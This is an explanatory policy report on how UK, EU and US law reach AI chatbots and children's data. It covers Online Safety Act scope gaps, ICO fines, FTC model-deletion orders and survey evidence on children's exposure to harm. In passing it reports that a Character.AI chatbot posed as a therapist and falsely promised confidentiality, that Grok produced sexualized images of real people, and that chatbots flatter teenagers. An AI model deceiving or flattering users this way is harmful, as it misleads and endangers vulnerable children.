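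Independent auditors must check the companies' compliance every year at the companies' expense. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. British law gives outsiders much less information, as most risk assessments stay inside the company. The EU law has no equivalent of section 49, so a company that follows an industry code of conduct may still be in breach.

The category of mental wellbeing is broad enough to include a teenager's dependence on a flattering chatbot. But the Commission could designate ChatGPT only by treating it as a search engine. The resulting duties are due by January 2027, and it is still unclear how far they extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search. Like the UK, the EU is fitting chatbots into categories that legislators wrote for other products.

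### Why standalone chatbots fell outside

The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one where a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. The Act's other main categories are search services, which let people search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer from December 18, 2025, set out what this meant for AI. The Act does not regulate a chatbot if it meets all three of these conditions:

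- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

If the 14-year-old with the song lyrics talks to a companion app that only generates text from its own model, and the app refuses sexual requests, the Act does not apply. The company does not have to do a children's risk assessment, even if most of its users are his age. The app becomes a search service if the company adds web search, or a user-to-user service if it lets him share characters or conversations with other users. Neither change affects how the chatbot talks to him. If he posts one of the chatbot's replies on a social network, the Act treats it like a post written by a human, so it covers words that it did not cover in the chat.

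Parliament made the Act's scope very wide in other respects. The government estimated that it would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, and Smith lists fundraising sites, online marketplaces and collaborative encyclopedias among the services covered. On all of these, one person posts something and another sees it, whereas in a companion app the company's own product writes the content. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eleven months before the Act passed, but the Act's categories came from a debate about social media that had begun years earlier.

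A chatbot conversation is also harder to observe than a public post. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours. Parents and regulators rarely see what goes wrong. Ofcom found in November 2026 that children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship, so these private conversations are not a marginal use.

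### The Grok case

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X and as a separate service. Around the start of 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualized images, many of which appeared publicly on X. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January.

X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could examine whether the company had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images there. According to DCMS, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way because of the Act's scope. Ofcom's powers therefore depended on where the user had typed the request, even though the company's technology could produce the same image in either place.

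The rules on pornography didn't close the gap. They require services that publish pornography to keep children from seeing it, which doesn't help a woman who objects to a pornographic image of her existing at all.

Cheshire told MPs in October 2026 that X had changed its behavior, and he offered this as an early example of the Act's effect. If he is right, that is evidence that the duties help where they apply, and it makes leaving many chatbots outside them harder to defend.

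### The 2026 powers and Kidron's objection

Parliament responded with two laws. One, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or assist certain crimes. According to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), ministers must report on their progress by December 31, 2026.

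The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which accompanied the proposal in March, explains why the government chose a power to make regulations instead of setting detailed rules immediately. Chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks, and the government said it lacked evidence about which duties would be effective. The regulations could impose duties like the existing ones on illegal content, exempt some services and set thresholds for others. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve them.

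Baroness Kidron of 5Rights attacked the proposal in the House of Lords, arguing mainly that the power deals only with illegal harms and so fails to address harms to children (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The original Act protects children from a lot of lawful material. For example, a forum has to shield them from lawful posts that promote eating disorders or dangerous stunts. Regulations under section 216A could require a standalone chatbot to reduce the risk of illegal content, such as encouragement to suicide, but couldn't require it to stop promoting dangerous stunts. They generally couldn't cover flattery or romantic talk either.

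Kidron also objected that the clause did not define a chatbot and covered any internet service capable of generating AI content, although officials had told her they intended to narrow it later. She said it added nothing on enforcement, and that a family whose child was in trouble with a chatbot had "nowhere to turn", because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police see no perpetrator to pursue.

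She proposed criminal offenses instead. One of her amendments would have made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to supply a chatbot that produced material promoting terrorism or that the supplier had not assessed for that risk. The offense would have taken effect without further regulations, but because it covered any chatbot that "produces" such material, a developer might have been prosecuted for a failure that careful testing had missed. The minister asked for "breathing space" to consult and reminded peers that they could reject the eventual regulations. Kidron answered that the power left too much to "one person in one department". The final Act kept the government's power and still limited it to illegal harms.

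The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 covers a broader range of harms but provides narrower remedies. It added section 214A, which lets ministers make companies restrict children's access to a service or to particular features to protect them from harm. The harm does not have to come from illegal content. Winston Taylor lists limits on daily use and time of day, and restrictions on contact with strangers, as examples. A regulation could limit how long the boy talks to his companion app, but the listed powers are about access and would not obviously let ministers control what the app says during that time.

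The government's first major use of its new powers over children's access will be a ban on social media for under-16s, which it plans to bring into force from spring 2027. In June, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the wider package would curb chatbots. But a minister told MPs in November that the ban itself would capture "user-to-user platforms whose purpose is to enable online interaction", as Smith notes. That category would again exclude standalone chatbots.

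On December 8, 2026, the government began a seven-week consultation on how to use section 216A. The consultation asks only how to close the gap, and proposes a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). It covers image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf", which would include AI agents. Under the plans DCMS describes, companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service generates illegal content, and would face the same maximum fines as other services. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government says it will lay regulations that year. No regulations yet apply the Act's duties to standalone chatbots.

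### Three ways to define scope

A legislature can define which products a law covers by type, likely audience or capability. The table applies one British example of each test to four products. The capability test is the broad wording that Kidron criticized.

| Product | Type: Online Safety Act as passed | Audience: UK design code | Capability: any online service able to generate AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
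| Companion app without search, sharing or pornography, popular with teenagers | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant that searches the web | Covered, at least for search | Covered | Covered |
| Coding assistant sold only to businesses, without web search | Outside | Probably outside | Covered unless exempt |
| Hobby forum without AI features | Covered | Covered if children are likely to use it | Outside |

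Defining scope by type gives companies the most certainty, since a company knows whether its users can see each other's posts. But the definition is based on how products worked when legislators wrote it, and small technical choices can determine whether the Act applies. A company that wants to avoid the Act could leave out web search, which might make its chatbot less accurate without making it any safer.

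A test based on audience adapts better. The design code, for example, applied to chatbots without amendment once children started using them. The Online Safety Act also has an audience test, in its children's access assessment, but it applies only to the listed types of service, so it did not cover the companion app used by many teenagers. Parliament could have applied the children's duties to every online service that children are likely to use, though this would have required shops and news sites to carry out risk assessments too. The audience test has a more basic limit for frontier models, because it gives no reason to regulate an agent that works overnight on a company's software, however dangerous the agent might be.

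Capability is the only one of these tests that still tracks the source of the risk when no child, or no user at all, is present. But it can be too broad, because a general-purpose model can write a love letter, a tax form or a computer virus. A law that covers every system able to do some harmful thing may therefore cover nearly every system. California's definition of a companion chatbot, for example, covers some general assistants. The Crime and Policing Act avoids this problem in one area by making it a crime to supply a tool "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, so it suits a dedicated "nudification" app better than a general image model that someone misuses.

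Laws on frontier models often use training compute as a stand-in for capability because developers can measure it before release. Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to set which developers must test their models, but the threshold does not identify the behaviors those developers should test for. It can also go out of date, as the Online Safety Act's categories did, if developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Section 216A lets ministers revise that Act's scope without a new Act of Parliament, but even with that power, the UK will have taken at least three years to bring standalone chatbots under its duties.

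## What can children's privacy regulators order a company to do?

Privacy regulators can already act against chatbots that the Online Safety Act left out, because a chatbot that stores a child's messages is processing personal data. Under the GDPR, a regulator can warn or reprimand a company, fine it, order it to comply or to erase data, and in the most serious cases ban the processing. American regulators also use model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data.

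### Warnings and fines in the United Kingdom

A warning is the easiest of these remedies to issue. In March 2026 the ICO published an open letter telling social media and video platforms with a minimum age to stop relying on children to state their own ages. It also asked Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X to show how their age checks met its expectations, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*. Companies can ignore a letter, but the ICO had fined two companies a few weeks before it sent these.

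The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (ICO, *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures*, 2026). In February 2026 it fined the discussion platform Reddit £14.47 million and MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590.

Both companies had used the data of children under 13 without a lawful basis. Under UK law, a child aged 13 or older can consent to an online service's use of their data. For a younger child, a parent must give or authorize consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check. Imgur's terms allowed younger children to use the site under parental supervision, but MediaLab neither asked users their age nor sought parents' consent. When the ICO asked how MediaLab obtained parental consent, the company pointed to a pop-up that asked whoever was registering to accept personalized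 advertising, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026).

Reddit's terms banned children under 13, but it didn't check users' ages until July 2025. Reddit argued that it could process these children's data because it needed the data to fulfill a contract with them. The ICO rejected this argument, reasoning that Reddit had no contract with these children because its terms excluded them, so it had made no offer for them to accept.

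Neither company had completed a DPIA on its use of children's data during the period in question. The DPIA requirement widened the case against MediaLab because it protects everyone under 18. The ICO estimated that the unlawful processing affected 46,265 to 95,971 children under 13, while the missing DPIA potentially affected 70,538 to 181,166 children. The missing DPIA accounted for £82,215 of the fine, about a third.

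The ICO tied Reddit's missing assessment to the content children could see. Reddit let teenagers aged 13 to 17 use a platform where they were at high risk of encountering pornography and material about suicide and self-harm, and it had not assessed that risk before January 2025. In the ICO's view, moderators did not make up for this, because they mostly remove content after it has been available for some time.

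MediaLab at first told the ICO that it did "not believe a DPIA is in fact necessary". In May 2025 it said it was preparing one, and in August it said it would not finish before Imgur left the UK. The DPIA it submitted that October covered its decision to block British users, and the ICO held that this assessment had no bearing on the breach. MediaLab later accepted that it should have done an assessment before processing any child's data. An AI developer could likewise produce a competent assessment of the wrong risk, so a regulator that requires assessments also needs to read them.

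Both cases took years.

| | Reddit | MediaLab (Imgur) |
|---|---|---|
| Failings began | May 2018 | September 2021, when MediaLab bought Imgur |
| ICO issued provisional findings | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Failings ended | July 2025 | September 2025, when Imgur blocked UK users |
| ICO imposed the fine | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Time from first breach to fine | About 7 years 9 months | About 4 years 4 months |

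Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement* gives the start date for Reddit. Much of the delay came before the formal investigations. The ICO reviewed risky services in May 2021 and identified Imgur as a site of interest, but it did not write to MediaLab until August 2024. The fine came less than 18 months later. Even 18 months is slow for frontier models, since a developer may replace its main model several times in that period, and the fine could then concern a model that nobody uses any more.

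The MediaLab fine was also modest. The ICO first proposed £393,000, then took account of the company's acceptance of its findings and its promise to fix the problems. The final fine was roughly £2.60 to £5.35 for each affected child under 13. Reddit's fine was much larger, and the company has appealed to a tribunal, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026). Reddit called it "counterintuitive" for a privacy regulator to demand that it collect more information about its users, as London Loves Tech's *ICO fines Reddit more than £14 million* reports.

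### A compulsory assessment, after the company had left

The ICO cannot ask a court to block a website in the UK, though Ofcom can. MediaLab withdrew Imgur from the UK without such an order, 20 days after the ICO told the company that it intended to impose a fine. The ICO called this a "commercial decision", while Lewis Silkin's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026) argues that the timing reflected how serious the findings were. The withdrawal cut off adults as well as children, some of whom had been exposed to sexual and violent images on the site.

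MediaLab has promised to complete a DPIA focused on children and introduce age checks before it relaunches Imgur in the UK. If a high risk remains and it must therefore consult the ICO, it will not process British users' data again until the consultation ends. The ICO says it may take further action if the company returns without these measures.

For a frontier model, this arrangement would be more useful than a fine, because the company has to do the assessment before anyone can use the product. But the ICO obtained it only from a company that had broken the law for four years and left the market.

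### COPPA and actual knowledge

American children's privacy law has a narrower scope. COPPA covers only children under 13, so it would not help the 14-year-old with the song lyrics. If a service is not directed to children, COPPA applies only when the operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Statistics showing that many children probably use the service are not enough, though they could bring it within the scope of the UK design code.

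The standard gives the operator of a general-purpose assistant a reason not to ask users their age. It is also hard to apply to chatbots, because children may reveal their age in conversation. If a girl mentions that she is in fourth grade, the company's servers hold good evidence of her age even if no employee has read the conversation.

The 2025 revision of the COPPA rule requires a company to obtain separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained that disclosure for training AI is not integral. A toy company therefore can't send recordings from its talking bear to a model developer for training just because a parent agreed to let the child use the bear. The revised rule also bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires a written retention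 policy.

The separate consent requirement applies when a company discloses children's data to others. A developer that collects children's conversations through its own assistant and trains its own model on them is not disclosing them. It still needs parental consent to collect and use the conversations, but the parent might not get a separate choice about training.

### The WW/Kurbo order

The FTC first used model deletion in a COPPA case in 2022, against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The app recorded children's names, email addresses, birth dates, weight, food intake and physical activity.

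According to the FTC (2022), the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were at least 13. Hundreds of users who did so later changed their profile birth dates to show they were under 13, but kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. Parents who signed up their children saw a notice about data collection only if they clicked a link buried among others. The companies kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

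The Department of Justice filed the case on the FTC's behalf, together with a settlement that a federal court approved on March 3, 2022. The companies had to pay $1.5 million and delete the data they had collected unlawfully, unless a parent consented to them keeping it. Millar and Marshall note that the companies had 30 days to do this. In future, the companies could keep a child's data for no more than a year after the child last used the app.

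The order also required the companies to destroy any "affected work product", which meant any model or algorithm they had built "in whole or in part" with the children's data. They had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. The theory is that a company should not keep benefiting from data it had no right to collect. A company that deletes the records but keeps an algorithm trained on them still has much of what made the records valuable.

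The order may not have destroyed anything of the kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) says that the FTC did not allege that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data, and nobody had identified any affected work product. The FTC had used the remedy a year earlier against Everalbum, a photo storage app that did have a model to delete. Everalbum had trained facial recognition on users' photos without their express consent. The Kurbo order is a precedent for the legal power, but it isn't evidence of how deletion works in practice.

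### Alexa

In 2023, the FTC and the Department of Justice brought a case against Amazon that centered on AI training. They alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely by default and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were useful for training Alexa to understand children.

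Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The order required it to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, and barred it from creating or improving its products with data covered by a deletion request. It did not require Amazon to destroy the models behind Alexa.

The FTC required Kurbo to destroy any models built from the data, and Kurbo may not have had any. It accepted a limit on future use from Amazon, whose Alexa models ran in millions of homes. The size of the product may explain the difference, but two negotiated settlements can't prove it. An AI developer's lawyers would still cite the more lenient Alexa settlement first.

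### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to a statement by Commissioner Holyoak, the agency wanted to know users' ages, how long they spent with the chatbots, which characters they preferred and how common sexually themed exchanges were.

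The FTC issued these orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Companies must answer them, so the agency gets information that parents and researchers can't. The study can inform later cases, but it does not by itself require a company to change its chatbot. One recipient, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy about 13 months after the orders.

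In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports. The subpoenas are part of a separate investigation into potential violations of consumer protection law, which the agency opened in the summer of 2026. An agency that polices children's privacy is thus investigating frontier developers over safety, although the investigation need not involve children's data.

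### Suspension in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used the most drastic remedy against AI chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. In March it imposed a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of Italians' data. The regulator's concerns included the legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks.

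OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy in response. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age question, fuller privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI made these changes quickly, but they were modest, since a child can lie about their age.

The Garante imposed fines much later, fining OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and Replika's maker €5 million in 2025. OpenAI called the amount disproportionate and appealed, and a Rome court reportedly annulled its fine in March 2026. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) treats the Replika case as a sign that age verification is the most immediate test for companion apps.

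A suspension works quickly because the company loses users and income until it makes changes. The regulator can also reverse a suspension, so it can impose one before settling every question of law. But everyone in the country loses the service, including adults whose data the company handled lawfully.

### Could a regulator delete a frontier model?

Suppose the boy with the song lyrics has a ten-year-old sister who uses the same assistant. The company knows her age, doesn't have her parents' consent, and trains its next model on her conversations. A regulator finds out a year later and wants to issue an order like the one in Kurbo.

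The company can delete her account and conversation logs fairly easily. It would also have to find her conversations in the training files, including any backups or filtered copies. The Kurbo wording covers any model built "in whole or in part" with her data, so the company could have to delete a model trained on trillions of words because of one girl's conversations. If the company used that model's replies to train a smaller one, the smaller model may also be covered. Business customers may have their own adapted versions. If the company published the model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it responds), other people have copies that the company can't recall.

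Removing only the girl's data from the finished model is difficult because a model does not store its training text as separate records. During training, software repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Her conversations change many weights, and other people's text changes the same ones. Engineers have no practical way to identify her share and subtract it.

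A developer can be sure of removing a child's influence on a model by retraining it without her data. If the developer has a copy of the model saved before it trained on her conversations, it could start from that copy. This may be affordable if the developer used her data only in a short final stage of training. If it used her data near the beginning, it would have to repeat most of the original training.

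Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, train the finished model further so that it stops reproducing particular information. It is hard to prove that these methods have removed the information rather than just suppressed it, and later training can sometimes bring it back. A filter that blocks certain replies does even less to remove the information, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

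Whether suppression is good enough depends on the purpose of the order. If the regulator worries that the model could reveal the girl's address, a well-tested filter may protect her. But the Kurbo remedy is meant to deprive the company of what it gained from the data, and a company that merely hides the information keeps that gain.

A threat to delete a whole model is hard to believe if a billion people use it. Hospitals, schools and software companies would lose a tool they depend on over a breach they had no part in. A court might well find this disproportionate, and the company would know that. The more people rely on a model, the less its developer has to fear from a deletion order, although a popular model may also have taken in more children's data.

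A regulator could make the threat more credible by ordering deletion in stages. The company would delete the logs and training files immediately, leave the data out of its next model, and retire the current one by a fixed date. Developers replace their models often, so users would lose less than in a sudden shutdown. The company would still profit from the data in the meantime, but the regulator could set the fine to account for that. The regulator would also need access to the training records to check that the next model excluded the data, since a sworn statement alone would be weak evidence.

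Deletion may be easier to order against a company that is already failing. When Character Technologies went bankrupt, it offered its models, training datasets and users' conversations for sale or license. During testing, one of its chatbots had posed as a therapist and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a bidder offered $10 million for the company's user data, which state attorneys general say includes 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors.

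In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should halt the sale of Character.AI's data and models until it knows how the company built them. The models may derive from data the company had no right to collect or use. A bankrupt company can't plausibly argue that deletion would ruin a thriving business. But the court has a reason to preserve the models, because creditors want to be paid and the models are among the company's few remaining valuable assets. The judge approved a $10 million bid as the opening offer for an auction scheduled for December 1, 2026, on condition that the company reveal who was behind the bid.

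Even a deletion order that worked perfectly would do little to change a model's behavior. Suppose the company destroys the model and uses the same methods to train a new one without the girl's conversations. The new model's training data would be lawful, but it would probably flatter her brother about his lyrics just as the old one did. If the developer had trained the original model only on lawfully obtained data, the regulator would have had no grounds for ordering deletion, however badly the model treated him.

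## Have these laws made children safer?

Children's online safety laws have changed what companies do, but there is little evidence so far that they have made children safer. This is hard to judge partly because "safer" can mean several things. Researchers distinguish outputs, such as a new default setting, from outcomes, which are the effects on children, including what they encounter online and how they fare in life.

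Suppose a video app turns off autoplay for teenagers. The new setting is an output. If teenagers then see fewer videos promoting extreme dieting, their exposure to harm has fallen, and if they also eat and sleep better, their wellbeing has improved. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, because teenagers can turn autoplay back on, or they can see fewer of these videos and still be miserable for other reasons.

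### What companies changed

The best evidence on outputs comes from two studies by Steve Wood, the former ICO official. The earlier one, *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), found 128 changes to better protect children between 2017 and 2024, based on announcements on the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Of these, 63 were protections by default, such as accounts that start out private. Another 37 were tools that work only if a child or parent uses them, 21 gave families information, and seven offered support, such as ways to report abuse.

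The busiest year was 2021, with 42 changes. Companies had to conform to the UK design code from that September, and Wood thinks it reasonable to conclude that legislation and regulation drove them to act.

The timing fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The EU was negotiating its Digital Services Act in the same year, and Wood notes that companies often act before a law binds them, either to show that they can regulate themselves or to influence what regulators will expect. Companies also have more reason to publicize changes near a deadline, including those they would have made anyway. The case for the code's influence is stronger for changes that match its specific requirements, such as private accounts, than for the total number of changes.

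Counting announcements also gives a default that protects millions of teenagers the same weight as a new help page. Wood asked 50 companies for information, but only eight replied, with limited answers. He recommended that companies state which countries each change applies to. This would help identify what caused a change, because one made only in the UK is more likely to be a response to British law.

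### The shift toward parental controls

Wood's second study, *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (5Rights Foundation, 2026), recorded 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. Only five platforms answered his questions, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to answer.

The two totals are not comparable because the studies cover different periods and companies, but Wood could compare the same four firms over time. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026), these firms' largest category of change was default protections in the first study and tools such as parental controls in the second. Across the other platforms, default measures were still the most common, especially age checks.

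Whether a protection works depends partly on who has to act. A private-by-default account protects a child even if the parents have never heard of the setting, while a parental control works only if a parent learns that it exists, sets it up and keeps it on despite the child's objections. Many parents know little about the apps. Ofcom found that only 32% of parents could identify 13 as the minimum age most services set. Wood cites evidence that few families use parental controls and that the controls don't work very well. They can also intrude on a teenager's independence. For example, the 14-year-old with the song lyrics might not want his mother to read them.

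The shift does not show that children at the four firms have less protection than before. Both studies counted new changes, so an account setting that became private in 2021 still protects children in 2026 without adding to the later total. In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, an essay on the two studies, Posos Devrani (2026) suggests that the big companies had already built their main defaults and may now be putting their effort into measures that are "easier to announce and harder to verify". The possible turn to such measures is worrying because there is little independently audited evidence on how many families use the new tools or whether they help. A count of announced improvements would also miss any protection that a company had quietly weakened.

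For AI chatbots, even the link between law and company behavior is unclear. Wood also found new protections in chatbots but could not tell what prompted them. He suggests that American lawsuits over children's suicides and new state laws may have contributed, as Posos Devrani reports.

### What children encounter

Ofcom surveyed children in spring 2025, before the Online Safety Act's children's duties took effect on July 25, and again in November and December, about four months later. It published the results in *Children's Online Experiences* in May 2026.

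A research firm recruited the children through parents who belong to online survey panels. The comparison uses answers from 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in the first wave and 1,625 in the second. Each child read a list of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content, described in simple language, and said which they had seen or heard online in the past four weeks. "Most harmful" in the table means the Act's primary priority content, such as material that encourages self-harm.

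| Children aged 11 to 17 who said they had | Before the duties | After the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Seen any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| Seen the most harmful types | 30% | 31% |
| Seen bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Seen something inappropriate that upset or scared them | 29% | 24% |
| Been always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age | 81% | 74% |

The rise from 70% to 73% could be chance. For percentages around this level, the difference between two waves with this many respondents must be at least 3.5 percentage points to be statistically significant, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, the survey's technical report. The true change was probably somewhere between a fall of half a point and a rise of six or seven, so the duties are unlikely to have reduced the share of children who see harmful content by much, at least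 in the first four months. The increase in bullying content was statistically significant.

The most encouraging result is the fall in the share of children who saw something that upset or scared them. Ofcom thinks this might reflect a decline in the most extreme material, but warns that children may not remember accurately what they saw or how they felt. The figure for the most harmful types of content stayed flat, which gives little support to Ofcom's explanation. The fall may also reflect children becoming more used to such content.

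The headline figure counts a child who read one unkind comment about somebody else the same as a child who watched 50 videos about self-harm. If a platform halved the number of violent videos it showed to children, most of those children would still have seen at least one, and the figure would hardly change. Ofcom does not yet separate single from repeated exposure, though it is considering doing so in future waves.

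The total was stable, but the shares for individual services changed. Among children who had seen the most harmful types of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share fell from 32% to 25% for YouTube and from 30% to 23% for Facebook. Some of this may be due to changes in which apps children use.

Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, covers a longer period and reaches a similar result. It is the first of the reviews that the Act requires at least every three years. Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. Casey (2026),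 in *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content faced*, reports that the Irish charity CyberSafeKids reached a similar conclusion in its annual report, published in September.

### Why exposure may not have fallen

One possible reason is that companies have not done what the duties require. Children most often encounter harmful content in personalized feeds. Of those who recalled seeing some, 35% said it appeared while they scrolled through their feed, and only 1% had searched for it. Ofcom asked TikTok and YouTube to explain by the end of April 2026 how they would make children's feeds safe. Neither committed to significant changes, and both maintained that their feeds were "already safe for children", according to STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*.

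The companies' own risk assessments support the same conclusion. wired-gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that no service rated itself as high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. In Ofcom's survey, 14% of the children asked about such content had seen some in the past four weeks. Both findings can be true, since each company rates only its own service. But Ofcom suggested that some companies had given weak reasons for their low ratings. A process duty loses most of its effect when the risk assessment is wrong, because a company that records a low risk has little to mitigate.

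Companies can reply to more complaints while removing less of the harmful content that children report. Among children who reported harmful content, the share whom the service told it would look into the matter rose from 13% to 27% after the duties began. The share who said the service had taken the content down fell from 41% to 27%, according to Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of reporting harmful content among 11-17 year olds*, which uses Ofcom's data. A regulator that counted only replies would have concluded that companies were handling complaints better. These figures come from a small group, since only about one in eight children who saw harmful content reported it, and some companies may have removed the content later.

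The duties may also have helped while other things got worse. Ofcom compared children before and after the law, with no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. News events alone can change what circulates. The American activist Charlie Kirk was shot between the two waves, and a 17-year-old on one of Ofcom's research panels described coming across footage of the shooting and then seeing it again in his TikTok feed.

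It is also too early to tell from the data whether the duties are badly designed or just poorly enforced. Companies have been adding age checks since the duties began, and Ofcom's main enforcement work is recent. LSE reports that enforcement by Ofcom, the ICO and the European Commission intensified in 2026 but had not yet changed companies' strategies more broadly. The data do rule out the claim that the duties quickly and substantially reduced the number of British children who see harmful content.

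### How children fare

Evidence on wellbeing is even weaker. Wood wrote in 2024 that there was a lack of good evidence on whether regulation protects children effectively, and Posos Devrani still described the question as open in July 2026. Internet Matters (2026), a British online safety organization, told the government that more children were reporting positive experiences online, and more were also reporting negative ones. A measure that averaged the two could stay the same even if some children's lives got much worse.

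Researchers disagree about how much harm there is for the laws to prevent. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames a phone-based childhood for the rise in adolescent mental illness since the early 2010s. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that he has mistaken correlation for causation. According to Wood's summary, a review of 40 studies that Odgers published in 2020 found no cause-and-effect relationship between smartphones or social media and adolescents' mental health. If the average effect of using social media is hard to detect, the effect of a law that changes a few of its features will be harder to detect.

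However, this debate is mostly about total use, whereas the laws regulate particular designs and content. A study could find that social media has no average effect on mood even if a feed full of self-harm videos seriously hurts a small number of children.

It is hard to test whether these laws have made children safer. The British duties took effect for every child on the same day, so there is no group of British children without them to compare against. Children in other countries are a poor substitute, because companies often make a change worldwide and don't always say where it applies. The most serious harms are also rare. If something happens to one child in 10,000, a survey of 1,625 children will probably not include any cases.

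New laws can also disrupt the measurements. An official UK survey estimated how many children use a false age online. Ofcom canceled its latest wave, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, which was due in 2026, because the method was no longer feasible after Ofcom's children's codes took effect. The planned ban on social media for under-16s will make it even harder to isolate the effect of the earlier duties.

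Experiments would give better answers. It would be wrong to show self-harm videos to randomly chosen children, but a company could introduce a new protection for a random half of its teenage users and compare how the two groups fare over several months. Companies already test new features this way to see whether people will watch for longer. Outside researchers can't run such tests without the company's help, and most companies did not answer Wood's letters.

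### Approval before launch

Wood would address the weak evidence by requiring companies to produce evidence earlier. His 2026 study proposes that the UK treat digital services for children more like physical products whose makers must prove them safe before sale. Companies would have to test high-risk services for child safety before launch, and independent bodies would test and certify them. Ofcom would have to approve the risk assessment before a high-risk feature reached children, and the ICO would have to approve the data protection assessment for new uses of children's data. Wood would also abolish the safe harbor for companies that follow Ofcom's codes, as Posos Devrani reports.

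Suppose a company wants to add a voice and long-term memory to a companion app popular with teenagers. Today the company would assess the risks itself and normally wouldn't need either regulator's approval. Under Wood's model, the features would stay off for children until an outside tester had examined them and both regulators had approved them.

Imgur stayed open to British children while MediaLab put off its assessment. If approval were required, children could not use a product until the regulator had seen the assessment, so a slow company would lose income and have a reason to submit good evidence promptly. Approval would also catch companies that rate their own risks too low, because someone else would check the rating before the product reached children. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children but tech giants responses* makes the moral case that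 companies should not use children "as guinea pigs for untested and risky products".

Companies and regulators learn about many harms only when people use a product. Crash tests work because the same physics applies in every crash. But a companion app's effect on a lonely teenager may depend on months of conversation, and the danger on a social network often comes from what other users post. Before launch, a tester can check that a companion app's memory is off by default, or simulate conversations to see whether it gives instructions for self-harm, but would struggle to find out whether a real 14-year-old will stop seeing his friends after months of use.

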